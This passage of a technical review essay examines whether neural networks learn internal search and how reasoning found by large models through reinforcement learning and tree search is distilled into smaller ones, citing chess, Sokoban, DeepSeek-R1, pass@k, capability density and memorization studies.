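A network that has learned from a search might store a vast number of judgements about board patterns, or it might have learned to search internally. The difference matters for the hypothesis because a search procedure could be much more general than a collection of judgements.

The case for an inner search is based on description length. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, argued that training tends to favour simple solutions and that a searcher is a highly compressed form of the behaviour it produces. A network that searches needs to store only a goal and a way of finding actions that achieve it, rather than a response to every situation. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth made the same point more forcefully, saying that a collection of responses to particular situations encodes behaviour much less compactly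 than a search with a simple objective.

The 2022 essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that a short description is of little use when computation is limited. The shortest sorting program may be one that shuffles a list until it is in order, but it is too slow to be useful. A trained network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer, so any computation it uses to evaluate bad options is unavailable for better judgement. The essay also argues that gradient training favours functions with a small norm, which need not have short descriptions. In modular addition the small-norm function also had a short description, but this may not be true in chess.

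The essay makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as solving random mazes. A network may learn to search on these tasks because no shortcut would work better.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "search". The essay uses it for a process that evaluates multiple candidates and returns the best. Wentworth uses it for any method that can solve a broad class of problems, and points out that people solve hard problems mostly by thinking about subproblems and analogies, without listing many options. A network could therefore search in Wentworth's sense while evaluating very few candidates.

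### Looking ahead inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of planning in Leela's network, which has 109 million parameters and 15 layers. The network had learned to match the results of tree searches run by an earlier version. They tested it without external search on 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker version couldn't. The network represents each of the 64 squares separately, so they could look for information about future moves in its representations of the squares where the pieces would land.

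They ran three tests, all concerned with the third move of the solution, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

- They replaced the network's internal data for one square with data from a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, doing this to the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the right first move by enough to turn a 50 per cent probability into 13 per cent. Other squares mattered much less.
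- They found a component that carries information from that square back to the square where the first move lands. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, was enough in over 10 per cent of puzzles to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less.
- They trained a simple program to read the third move from the network's internal data. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the landing square alone when they used a network with random parameters.

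The first two tests are more convincing because they show that the network uses the information and doesn't just contain it. But Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives, so they claim only that it looks ahead, not that it searches. They also chose puzzles where looking ahead was especially likely to help.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work on the same network. It found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was hard to detect. It also found some evidence of alternative lines of play, since disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to another. However, the results depended heavily on the type of position, and the component that mattered most in some puzzles played little part in others.

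A network cannot do a full search in a single pass. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are 27,000 ways to play the next three moves and about 22 billion ways to play the next seven. If the network follows only a few of these, something else must select them, most likely stored judgements. There is good evidence that such networks store judgements. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's network represented familiar chess concepts, such as the advantage of having both bishops, although it had never seen a human game.

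Stored judgements can also override the look-ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would choose after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer chose the right move but the final output didn't. Nearly half ended in checkmate. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed that look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but the late layers had replaced the winning move, often a sacrifice, with a safer one. When Sandmann and colleagues made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

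The search that supplies Leela's training targets would have solved these puzzles, giving the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. So the network had learned to play cautiously, which suits most positions, and did so where the search would not have. Removing the last layer would weaken the network overall, because that layer raises its rating from 1,670 to 2,268, although it also makes the network fail in some positions that the look-ahead had already solved.

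### Planning without a search to copy

Leela's network learned from a tree search, so its look-ahead might imitate that search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a Sokoban agent trained by reinforcement learning on rewards alone, without a planner or a built-in model of what each move would do.

Bush and colleagues could read from the player's memory whether it would later push a box off each square of the board, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, which Bush and colleagues compare to a parallel search from both ends. The player sometimes began a short route, found it blocked and replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues inserted a different plan into its memory,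 the player changed its moves to follow that plan. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the player's ability to benefit from extra thinking time.

This is better evidence for discovery than the chess networks provide, because nobody supplied a search algorithm. It also shows that a network can acquire something similar to tree search without copying one. But people designed the player in a way that helped. Its memory has the same 8 × 8 layout as the board, and the player runs three rounds of computation before each move, which makes it easy to extend a route from one square to the next. The result also fits the exception in the 2022 essay, since Sokoban puzzles vary a great deal and a single careless push can make one unsolvable.

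A plan written by a language model is weak evidence that the model searched internally. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined language models trained by reinforcement learning on a game with a 3 × 3 board. In one example, the strongest model chose the best available move and explained how it would force a win. However, the explanation got the number and positions of the pieces wrong. The paper takes this as a sign that the model was responding to features of the prompt rather than searching from the actual board position.

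## Reasoning models: long reasoning found by reinforcement learning and passed to small models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers, often trying one approach, checking it and switching to another. This working does roughly what tree search does in chess, but nobody programs the steps. OpenAI released the first prominent example, o1, in September 2024 but said little about its training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, then described its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and tested whether a small model needs a large one to learn from.

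DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek then trained the model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a program could check. For the first version, R1-Zero, each training step worked as follows.

1. The model attempted 32 questions, 16 times each.
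2. A program rewarded every attempt that reached the right answer or whose code passed the tests. It gave a second reward for putting the working and the answer in the required places.
3. Training made an attempt more likely if its reward was above the average for that question, and less likely if it was below.

The size of the adjustment depends on (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation, where r is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 attempts' rewards. Suppose four of the 16 are right and only correctness counts. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. Training can therefore only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally.

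Over 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million attempts, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as common, though "wait" hardly appeared until about step 4,000. The reward took no account of method or length, so it didn't directly encourage longer answers or the use of these words. The growth wasn't entirely spontaneous, though, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length at step 8,200, and both accuracy and length jumped at that point.

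R1-Zero's reasoning carries over to new problems of the same kind. It scored 88.1 per cent on a Chinese olympiad held after V3-Base's training data ended. This is a cleaner test than AIME 2024, since the model may have seen paraphrases of some AIME questions in training, as DeepSeek acknowledges. R1-Zero was much weaker at writing and open-ended questions, where no program can check the answer.

DeepSeek also tried an AlphaZero-style loop, in which tree search generated the training examples, but abandoned it. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and the company couldn't train a network to score partial solutions accurately enough to guide the search.

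### Small models trained on R1's answers

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages, using some examples that people had helped prepare. An intermediate version wrote several solutions to each reasoning problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. The company added 200,000 examples of other tasks and trained six smaller models on all of them by ordinary next-token prediction, with no reinforcement learning. The table shows R1 and four of the smaller models.

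| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion (of 671 billion) | 79.8% | 65.9% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 57.2% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 53.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 16.9% |

The largest of these students has about 1/21 as many parameters as R1 and needs far less memory. But R1 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, so the student's computation per token is only about 14 per cent lower. The 7B student uses about a fifth of R1's computation per token but scores 24 points lower on AIME.

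DeepSeek tested whether the teacher was necessary by training the base model of its 32B student with reinforcement learning instead, for over 10,000 steps.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

DeepSeek didn't give the two models the same amount of computation, and it isn't clear which one this favoured. At DeepSeek's settings, the directly trained model generated more than 5 million attempts, while the student made two or three passes over 800,000 examples. The student's own training therefore probably took much less computation. But its examples depended on a teacher, and producing R1-Zero, R1 and the examples took 147,000 GPU-hours in total (about $294,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price),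 not counting V3-Base's training. Nobody has reported how the 32B model would perform with that much reinforcement learning.

The comparison also doesn't show how much of the student's gain came from R1's long search and how much came from R1's much larger base model, which had more mathematical knowledge. A cleaner test would be to train a 32B model by reinforcement learning and then distil it into a fresh copy of the same base model.

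Mistral found a much smaller gap between distillation and reinforcement learning than DeepSeek did. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares the two companies' results. DeepSeek's averages over the four tests were 71.55 for distillation and 58.45 for reinforcement learning. Mistral's similar comparison, with a 24B model, gave 60.71 and 58.91. The paper concludes that distillation is a "necessary ingredient" for strong small models, but Mistral's difference of less than two points is weak support for that.

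A small model can apparently improve through direct reinforcement learning if it already knows enough to succeed sometimes, so the number of parameters is not the only obstacle. DeepSeek's early attempts with a 7B model and a 16B model failed because the models became repetitive as their answers grew longer. But after reinforcement learning, Qwen2-Math-7B, which had extra training in mathematics, scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for the ordinary instruction-trained version.

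### Feedback on every token

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, gives a better-controlled comparison. The team took an 8B student that had already trained on a teacher's answers and continued its training in two ways. Reinforcement learning brought its AIME 2024 score to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation brought it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800.

In off-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used, the student is trained on text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at each step, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that a student trained only on the teacher's text never sees the flawed partial solutions that it will produce itself, so it doesn't learn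 to recover from them. On-policy distillation also gives the student much more information than reinforcement learning does. For a 5,000-token answer, reinforcement learning gives a single reward, while the teacher gives 5,000 sets of probabilities.

Both of Alibaba's runs started with a teacher model's help, and the hours don't include training the teacher. The result is therefore better evidence about which way of passing on reasoning takes the fewest hours than about whether a small model could have found it alone.

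In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a 1.7B student learning from an 8B teacher rose from 10 per cent on AIME 2024 to above 41 within 150 updates. Reinforcement learning had reached about 25 per cent by that point and 35 after 240 updates. Preparing the teacher took only 105 steps of reinforcement learning. With ordinary on-policy distillation on a set of logic puzzles, the student's accuracy collapsed partway through training. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes another experiment, in which an 8B student reached 70 per cent in about 150 steps, using between a ninth and a thirtieth of the estimated compute needed to train it on more of the teacher's text. The figure of a thirtieth includes the compute the teacher would use to write that text.

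Developers have adopted this method. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for Alibaba's small models that handle images, and *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash also uses on-policy distillation. If a company wants the large model anyway, training it adds no cost to making the small one.

### Whether reinforcement learning finds new reasoning

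These results are evidence of discovery only if reinforcement learning found something the base model hadn't already learned. V3-Base was trained on a great deal of worked mathematics, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Qwen2-Math-7B is a useful control because it came out a month before o1, so it can't have learned o1's style of reasoning. But it was still trained on plenty of human reasoning, including examples of people checking and correcting their work.

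Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, let models try each problem many times to test whether reinforcement learning discovers new reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of two problems per attempt, and training raises this to 80 per cent on the first and lowers it to zero on the second. Pass@1 rises from 5 to 40 per cent, but pass@100 falls from 99.4 to 50 per cent, because the base model would almost certainly solve both problems within 100 attempts, while the trained model never solves the second.

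To reduce noise, researchers generate n attempts, more than they need, and count the c correct ones. The chance that a random k of them include a correct one is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With eight attempts, two of them right, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79 per cent.

Yue and colleagues found this crossover in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The table shows a 7B model's results at different stages of reinforcement learning, on competition problems it hadn't trained on.

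| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, the base version of a 7B model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base version had also solved. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's working for 25 grade-school problems it rarely got right, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes good reasoning more likely but adds no new reasoning and reduces its variety.

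If these findings are right, R1-style training supports the reduction claim more than the discovery claim. The base model can already produce the solution, but it needs hundreds of attempts and someone to check them. Training lets it produce the solution in a single attempt, much as AlphaGo Zero's training taught its network to predict the moves its tree search would choose. If each attempt also gets longer, computation falls by less than the drop in attempts suggests.

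*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same pattern in a 1.5B model. It isolated 29 problems that the trained model got right but for which the base model's most likely answer was wrong. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Much of the gain from short training was better formatting. But another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent even when formatting didn't count, so longer training improved the reasoning somewhat.

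Other researchers disagree with Yue and colleagues mainly about the length of training. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, continued reinforcement learning for much longer, on a wider range of tasks. They report that *ProRL* uncovered strategies that the base model couldn't reach even with extensive sampling. However, they started from the 1.5B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so a much larger search had already supplied some of the reasoning. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from *ProRL* faded after thousands of steps and that performance sometimes began to fall. BroRL, the company's next method, makes more attempts at each question.

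*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) attributes shrinking coverage to a penalty that many training methods impose for moving away from the base model. It reports that models trained with a method that explores more widely solved problems the base model could not. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues left it out of their training runs and still saw coverage shrink. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum, which presents problems in a planned order.

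These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Pass@256 can't distinguish an impossible problem from a very hard one, since a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem would still fail all 256 attempts about 97 per cent of the time. In a training run with 16 attempts per question, the model would hardly ever solve that problem, so it would learn nothing from it directly. If it first became good at easier problems, its chance on the hard one might rise enough for it to earn a reward. Short runs would then seem only to sharpen what the model can already do, while long runs on a good range of problems could teach it to solve new ones. The evidence that long runs do this is still limited to a few methods and mostly small models.

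A 7B model distilled from R1 clearly outscored its base model on pass@k however many attempts both had, which Yue and colleagues take to mean that it had learned new patterns from its teacher. But *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) trained a 32B student on only 920 examples, in less than three hours on at most 16 GPUs, whereas reinforcement learning typically takes more than 64 GPUs and 48 hours. It seems unlikely that so few examples could teach a model mathematics it didn't know, so they may mostly have taught it to use what it already knew.

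### Why a student can hold what it cannot find

The idea that a small network may be able to hold a skill it can't learn unaided is older than language models. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014), Ba and Caruana trained networks with a single hidden layer to recognise speech sounds. One with about 12 million parameters had an error rate of 23.1 per cent when it learned from the correct labels, while a deeper network of the same size reached 21.9. When the shallow network instead learned to match the scores of a group of much better networks, its error rate fell to 21.6. The shallow network could therefore represent the better solution, but ordinary training hadn't found it. Ba and Caruana concluded that better ways of training shallow networks might exist.

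Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual loss. A network first produces a score zᵢ for every possible answer i, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a temperature T softens the result:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose a teacher looks at a handwritten 2 and gives scores of 10 to "2", 4 to "3" and 1 to "7". At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 99.7, 0.25 and 0.01 per cent, which tell the student little more than the label does. At a temperature of 5 they are 68, 21 and 11 per cent, and the student can see that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. If p is the teacher's softened probability, q the student's at the same temperature, and s the student's ordinary probability for the correct answer, the loss is

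−αT² Σ pᵢ log qᵢ − (1 − α) log s.

Here α sets the teacher's weight relative to the true label. The factor T² compensates for the weaker gradients at high temperatures.

A small network trained on the labels alone made 146 errors on 10,000 test digits. After distillation, the same network made 74 errors, while its teacher made 67. In another run, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training examples. Once they corrected its overall bias against answering "3", the student recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. Its only information about what a 3 looks like came from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

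Softened probabilities can't fully explain what R1's students gained, though, because the students learned from text alone. The useful extra information in that text is the written reasoning, which breaks a hard step from question to answer into easier ones, much as the half-trained teacher did for parity.

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) defines distillation as using a trained model, including its internal values, along with the usual labeled examples to produce a simpler model that gives nearly the same answers. Boix-Adserà proves that this can take much less data and computation than learning from scratch. One of his cases is the decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Researchers know no efficient general method for learning even fairly small trees from random examples. But if a network has learned such a tree, and simple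 weighted sums of its internal values reveal the conditions along the tree's branches, his algorithm can extract the tree efficiently. Nobody has shown that the reasoning of a language model meets either requirement.

### Multiplication without written steps

Multiplication shows most clearly the difference between being able to hold an algorithm and being able to find it, because researchers have examined both a network that succeeds and one that fails. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) trains GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with about 120 million parameters, to do long multiplication. The model learns this easily when it can write out the intermediate steps, and the method then gradually removes those steps.

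For 12 × 34, the model might first learn to write "48 + 360 = 408". Once it can do this, training removes the start of the working, so the model has to begin at "360" and work out the 48 internally. Training keeps removing steps until only "408" is left. The finished model multiplied pairs of nine-digit numbers with up to 99 per cent accuracy without writing any steps. With ordinary training on questions and answers, the same model couldn't multiply numbers longer than four digits.

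Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked for the reason in a much smaller transformer, with two layers. On four-digit numbers it was perfect after gradual removal of the steps, while ordinary training left it below 1 per cent. The middle digits of the answer cause the trouble. In 1,234 × 5,678 = 7,006,652, the last digit needs only 4 × 8 = 32. The thousands digit needs four products,

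4×5 + 3×6 + 2×7 + 1×8 = 60,

plus a carry of 6, which itself depends on six other products. The total is 66, so the digit is 6.

The successful network computes products of pairs of digits at early positions, stores them, and retrieves them to compute later digits. The ordinary network learns the digits at the ends of the answer, then stops improving because it hasn't formed the long-range connections required for the middle digits. As in parity, having only some of the right products helps little in computing a middle digit.

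Bai and colleagues then gave the ordinary network a small extra task during training, to predict the running total for each digit (32, 55, 66, 66 and so on in the example). It reached 99 per cent accuracy without writing out any working. So this network needed some signal about the intermediate results, but not a long written procedure that it could later shorten. A written procedure is one convenient source of that signal.

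The network stays the same size but takes less compute to run because it writes fewer tokens. But people supplied the multiplication method in every version. The results also hold only for numbers of the lengths used in training, whereas the schoolbook method works for numbers of any length.

### When distillation falls short

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how often student models agreed with their teachers on new inputs. They often disagreed substantially, even when the student had the same architecture as the teacher and could have matched it perfectly. The main obstacle was that training did not find the matching parameters unless the student started close to them. Closer agreement also didn't always make the student more accurate.

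The finding concerns image networks, but it applies equally to claims about reasoning. The 32B model distilled from R1 may solve many of the same problems using different methods, and its lower scores show that distillation did not transfer all of R1's ability.

Whether distillation saves computation also depends on whether the teacher's training is counted. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained many language models of different sizes and fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, its amount of training data and its teacher's loss. If a teacher already exists, or will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of computation, which grows with the size of the student. Beyond that, ordinary training catches up. If someone has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training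 is usually the better use of computation. A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student when the gap between them is too wide.

As an illustration, if each student saved about 16,000 GPU-hours, as Alibaba's did, and the teacher took 147,000 GPU-hours to train after pretraining, as R1 did, the savings would cover that training after about nine students. Fewer would be enough if the teacher were also useful in its own right. Apple's formula describes learning to predict ordinary text, so it may not hold for reasoning, where the alternative to distillation is reinforcement learning. But it counts against treating the R1 test as proof that small models need large ones, because, at least for text prediction, a small model trained directly can match a distilled one given enough data and computation.

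### Shortening the reasoning

Reinforcement learning made R1's answers long, and DeepSeek admits that the model still overthinks simple questions. The unnecessary length is an obvious target for later optimisation. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) groups the approaches to reducing it into controlling length when the model is in use, rewarding shorter answers during reinforcement learning, and distillation.

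The first needs little or no further training. Alibaba can stop Qwen3's reasoning when it reaches a chosen length and insert an instruction to answer at once. The model then answers from its unfinished reasoning, which the *Qwen3 Technical Report* says it was not trained to do. This ability probably comes from training the model to answer both with and without reasoning.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the third approach as using a compute-heavy model to explore and check, and training a lighter one to carry out the result quickly. The Kimi Team at Moonshot AI tried several versions of this in *Kimi k1.5* (2025). Their long-reasoning model scored 77.5 per cent on AIME 2024. The best short version scored 60.8 per cent with an average of about 3,300 tokens, well above the 9.3 per cent that *DeepSeek-R1* reports for GPT-4o, which doesn't write out long reasoning.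 Shortening the reasoning therefore preserved much of the gain, but far from all of it.

In *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation*, a small student model writes its own solution, a larger model rewrites it more concisely, and the student trains on the shorter version. This method assumes that larger models write more concisely, and *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) provides some support for that. Its 4B student soon picked up the more concise style of its 8B teacher. The student's answers became so much shorter that each training step took less time than a step of ordinary reinforcement learning, even with the teacher's extra computation.

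## How far whole language models can be shrunk

DeepSeek's small models kept much of R1's skill at mathematics. But a language model also has to know facts, and facts may not shrink the way a method of reasoning does. In a July 2024 post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Andrej Karpathy claimed that language models must grow before they can shrink. His claim depends on this difference between facts and reasoning.

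Karpathy argued that models are so large because training is wasteful. Developers train models to reproduce the internet, so the models can recite even the hashes of common numbers (random-looking strings produced by a fixed formula). A much smaller model might be able to think well, but ordinary text has examples of thinking "entangled" with facts, so a model has to learn both. Large models can help separate the two by rewriting the text in a cleaner form. Each generation of models would prepare better data for the next, and eventually a network the size of GPT-2, which had at most 1.5 billion parameters, would be strong by the standards of 2024, though it might lack some knowledge of chemistry.

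In October 2025 Karpathy returned to the idea in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He used the term "cognitive core" for a model stripped of most of its knowledge but not its algorithms for solving problems. He guessed that a billion parameters might be enough. Such a model would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up. He also suspected that current models rely too much on their knowledge, which makes them do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet.

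Patel thought the core might be far smaller than a billion parameters. He pointed out that gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, is much better than the original GPT-4, which he said had over a trillion. Karpathy replied that a model needs to store some basic knowledge, since one that had to look everything up couldn't reason without outside help.

Karpathy's proposal differs from pruning or distilling a particular network because the large model mainly supplies better training data. If he is right, small networks need large ones mostly because internet text is poor training data. Anyone who already had good data could train the small network directly, although Karpathy expects that developers would probably use distillation as well.

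Karpathy's interview also gives a reason to doubt the plan, which is that text written by models is much less varied than text written by people. His example is that ChatGPT seems to tell only about three jokes. He says that a model gets worse if it trains on too much of its own output, and that keeping the variety is still a research problem. Each generation in his plan would learn from text that an earlier model had rewritten, so the plan depends on solving that problem.

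Sean Goedecke's *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* gives two further reasons for doubt. People learn ways of reasoning from concrete examples, so a model that lost the examples might lose the ways of reasoning too. And if good reasoning depends on broad abstractions, a billion parameters may be too few to hold them. Goedecke cites Anthropic research in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large model also had patterns for "animal" and "pet". So far, both sides are relying on intuition. A fair test would give a small model trained on rewritten data and a large ordinary model the same new problems, with all the necessary facts in the input.

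### Capability per parameter

Small models have clearly improved. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how fast they are improving, using a quantity called capability density. A model's capability density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, divided by the number of parameters it actually has. For example, a 3-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 9-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

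1. They trained reference models with between 5 million and 828 million parameters on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula for the loss on benchmark answers, L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β), where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants.
2. They used existing well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a benchmark score.
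3. For each model they wanted to assess, they worked backwards from its score to the loss and then to N, with D fixed at 1 trillion tokens.

The first Llama model, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled roughly every 3.3 months. In a later version of the study, which covered 51 models released up to April 2025, the doubling time was 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. If that rate continued, density would double ten times in about three years, and a billion-parameter model could then match the scores of a trillion-parameter model.

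The individual density values are less certain than the trend. A 9-billion-parameter model with a density of 3 has an effective size of 27 billion parameters, more than 30 times the size of the largest reference model, so the formula extrapolates a long way. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that some models are over-optimised for the benchmarks and that test questions may have leaked into training data.

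Even an exact measurement of density would not show that anyone had compressed an algorithm, because density compares different models trained on different data. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of its growth to more and better training text. The first Llama trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Since the calculation assumes 1 trillion tokens for the reference model, a model trained on 15 times as much gets a higher density even if its design is no better. The result therefore shows that a given score needs fewer parameters than it used to, but the new model may reach that score by a different method or because it trained on more questions like those in the test.

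### Falling prices

A fall in the price of a given level of performance is even weaker evidence, because prices also reflect hardware and profit margins. Estimates of the fall vary widely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the price per token at equal performance. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark, which also depends on how many tokens a model writes. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds an index from the list prices of hundreds of models, adjusted for capability.

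| Source | Period | What was priced | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | April 2023 to March 2025 | A token, at equal performance | More than tenfold over the period |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | A benchmark run at a given score, using the most cost-efficient models | 5 to 10 times a year |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | A token, across the whole range of models | About 40% a year |

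Zhu's figure is much lower partly because it covers the whole market, whereas the others follow the cheapest way to reach a given level of capability. But when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model in the top quarter of capability, as measured at the start of the period, the price still fell by only about 57 per cent a year. The difference in periods may explain some of the gap, since Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu's 40 per cent figure is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from about 10 to 59 per cent, and it depends on which benchmarks are used to measure capability.

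The price per token can fall while the price of a finished task rises, because reasoning models generate many more tokens. Zhu found that the available data could not show whether the price per task had risen or fallen, and withdrew an earlier result on the question. The token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, so they could not show how each model's token use had changed.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the fall in prices. They used open models to remove the effect of profit margins, since any company can host an open model and competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices. They call the remaining improvement, about threefold a year, algorithmic progress. They use the term broadly, to include better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some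 of a model's parameters for each token.

New levels of performance are expensive when they first appear and quickly become cheaper, which resembles the pattern in the hypothesis. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range, while the cost of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. These are price trends across the industry, however, and the cheaper model may not contain the expensive model's algorithm.

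### How much a parameter can hold

There is better evidence about what can't be compressed. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the storage capacity of GPT-style transformers by training them on random sequences, which a network can predict only by memorising them. If a dataset contains 1 million random bits, and someone who has the trained network needs only another 600,000 bits to reconstruct it, then the network holds the other 400,000. Morris and colleagues increased the amount of data until the number of bits stored stopped rising, which happened at about 25 million bits for a network with 6.86 million parameters.

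Their overall estimate was about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 3.6 gigabytes. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times as much. A model like this can memorise only a small part of its training text and has to predict the rest from general patterns.

The networks that Morris and colleagues trained on real text memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With still more data, they memorised less and learned more reusable patterns, much as we would expect from Branwen's argument about the overgrown table of sums. Song and Ye's estimate for their small transformers was less than a quarter of 3.6, so that figure is not a universal constant.

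Storage capacity also limits how far engineers can shrink a model by rounding its parameters. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored nothing. Rounding to fewer than 16 bits may therefore lose little information. But if a network holds 3.5 bits per parameter, no file with fewer bits per parameter can preserve everything in it. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2024) reported that rounding harms heavily trained models more. One explanation is that longer training fills more of a model's capacity and leaves fewer bits unused.

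### Facts do not shrink with better training

If facts take up a fixed amount of space, better training methods should help small models reason without helping them remember much more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this with 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out, such as the year a little-known museum opened or an obscure researcher's field. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size.

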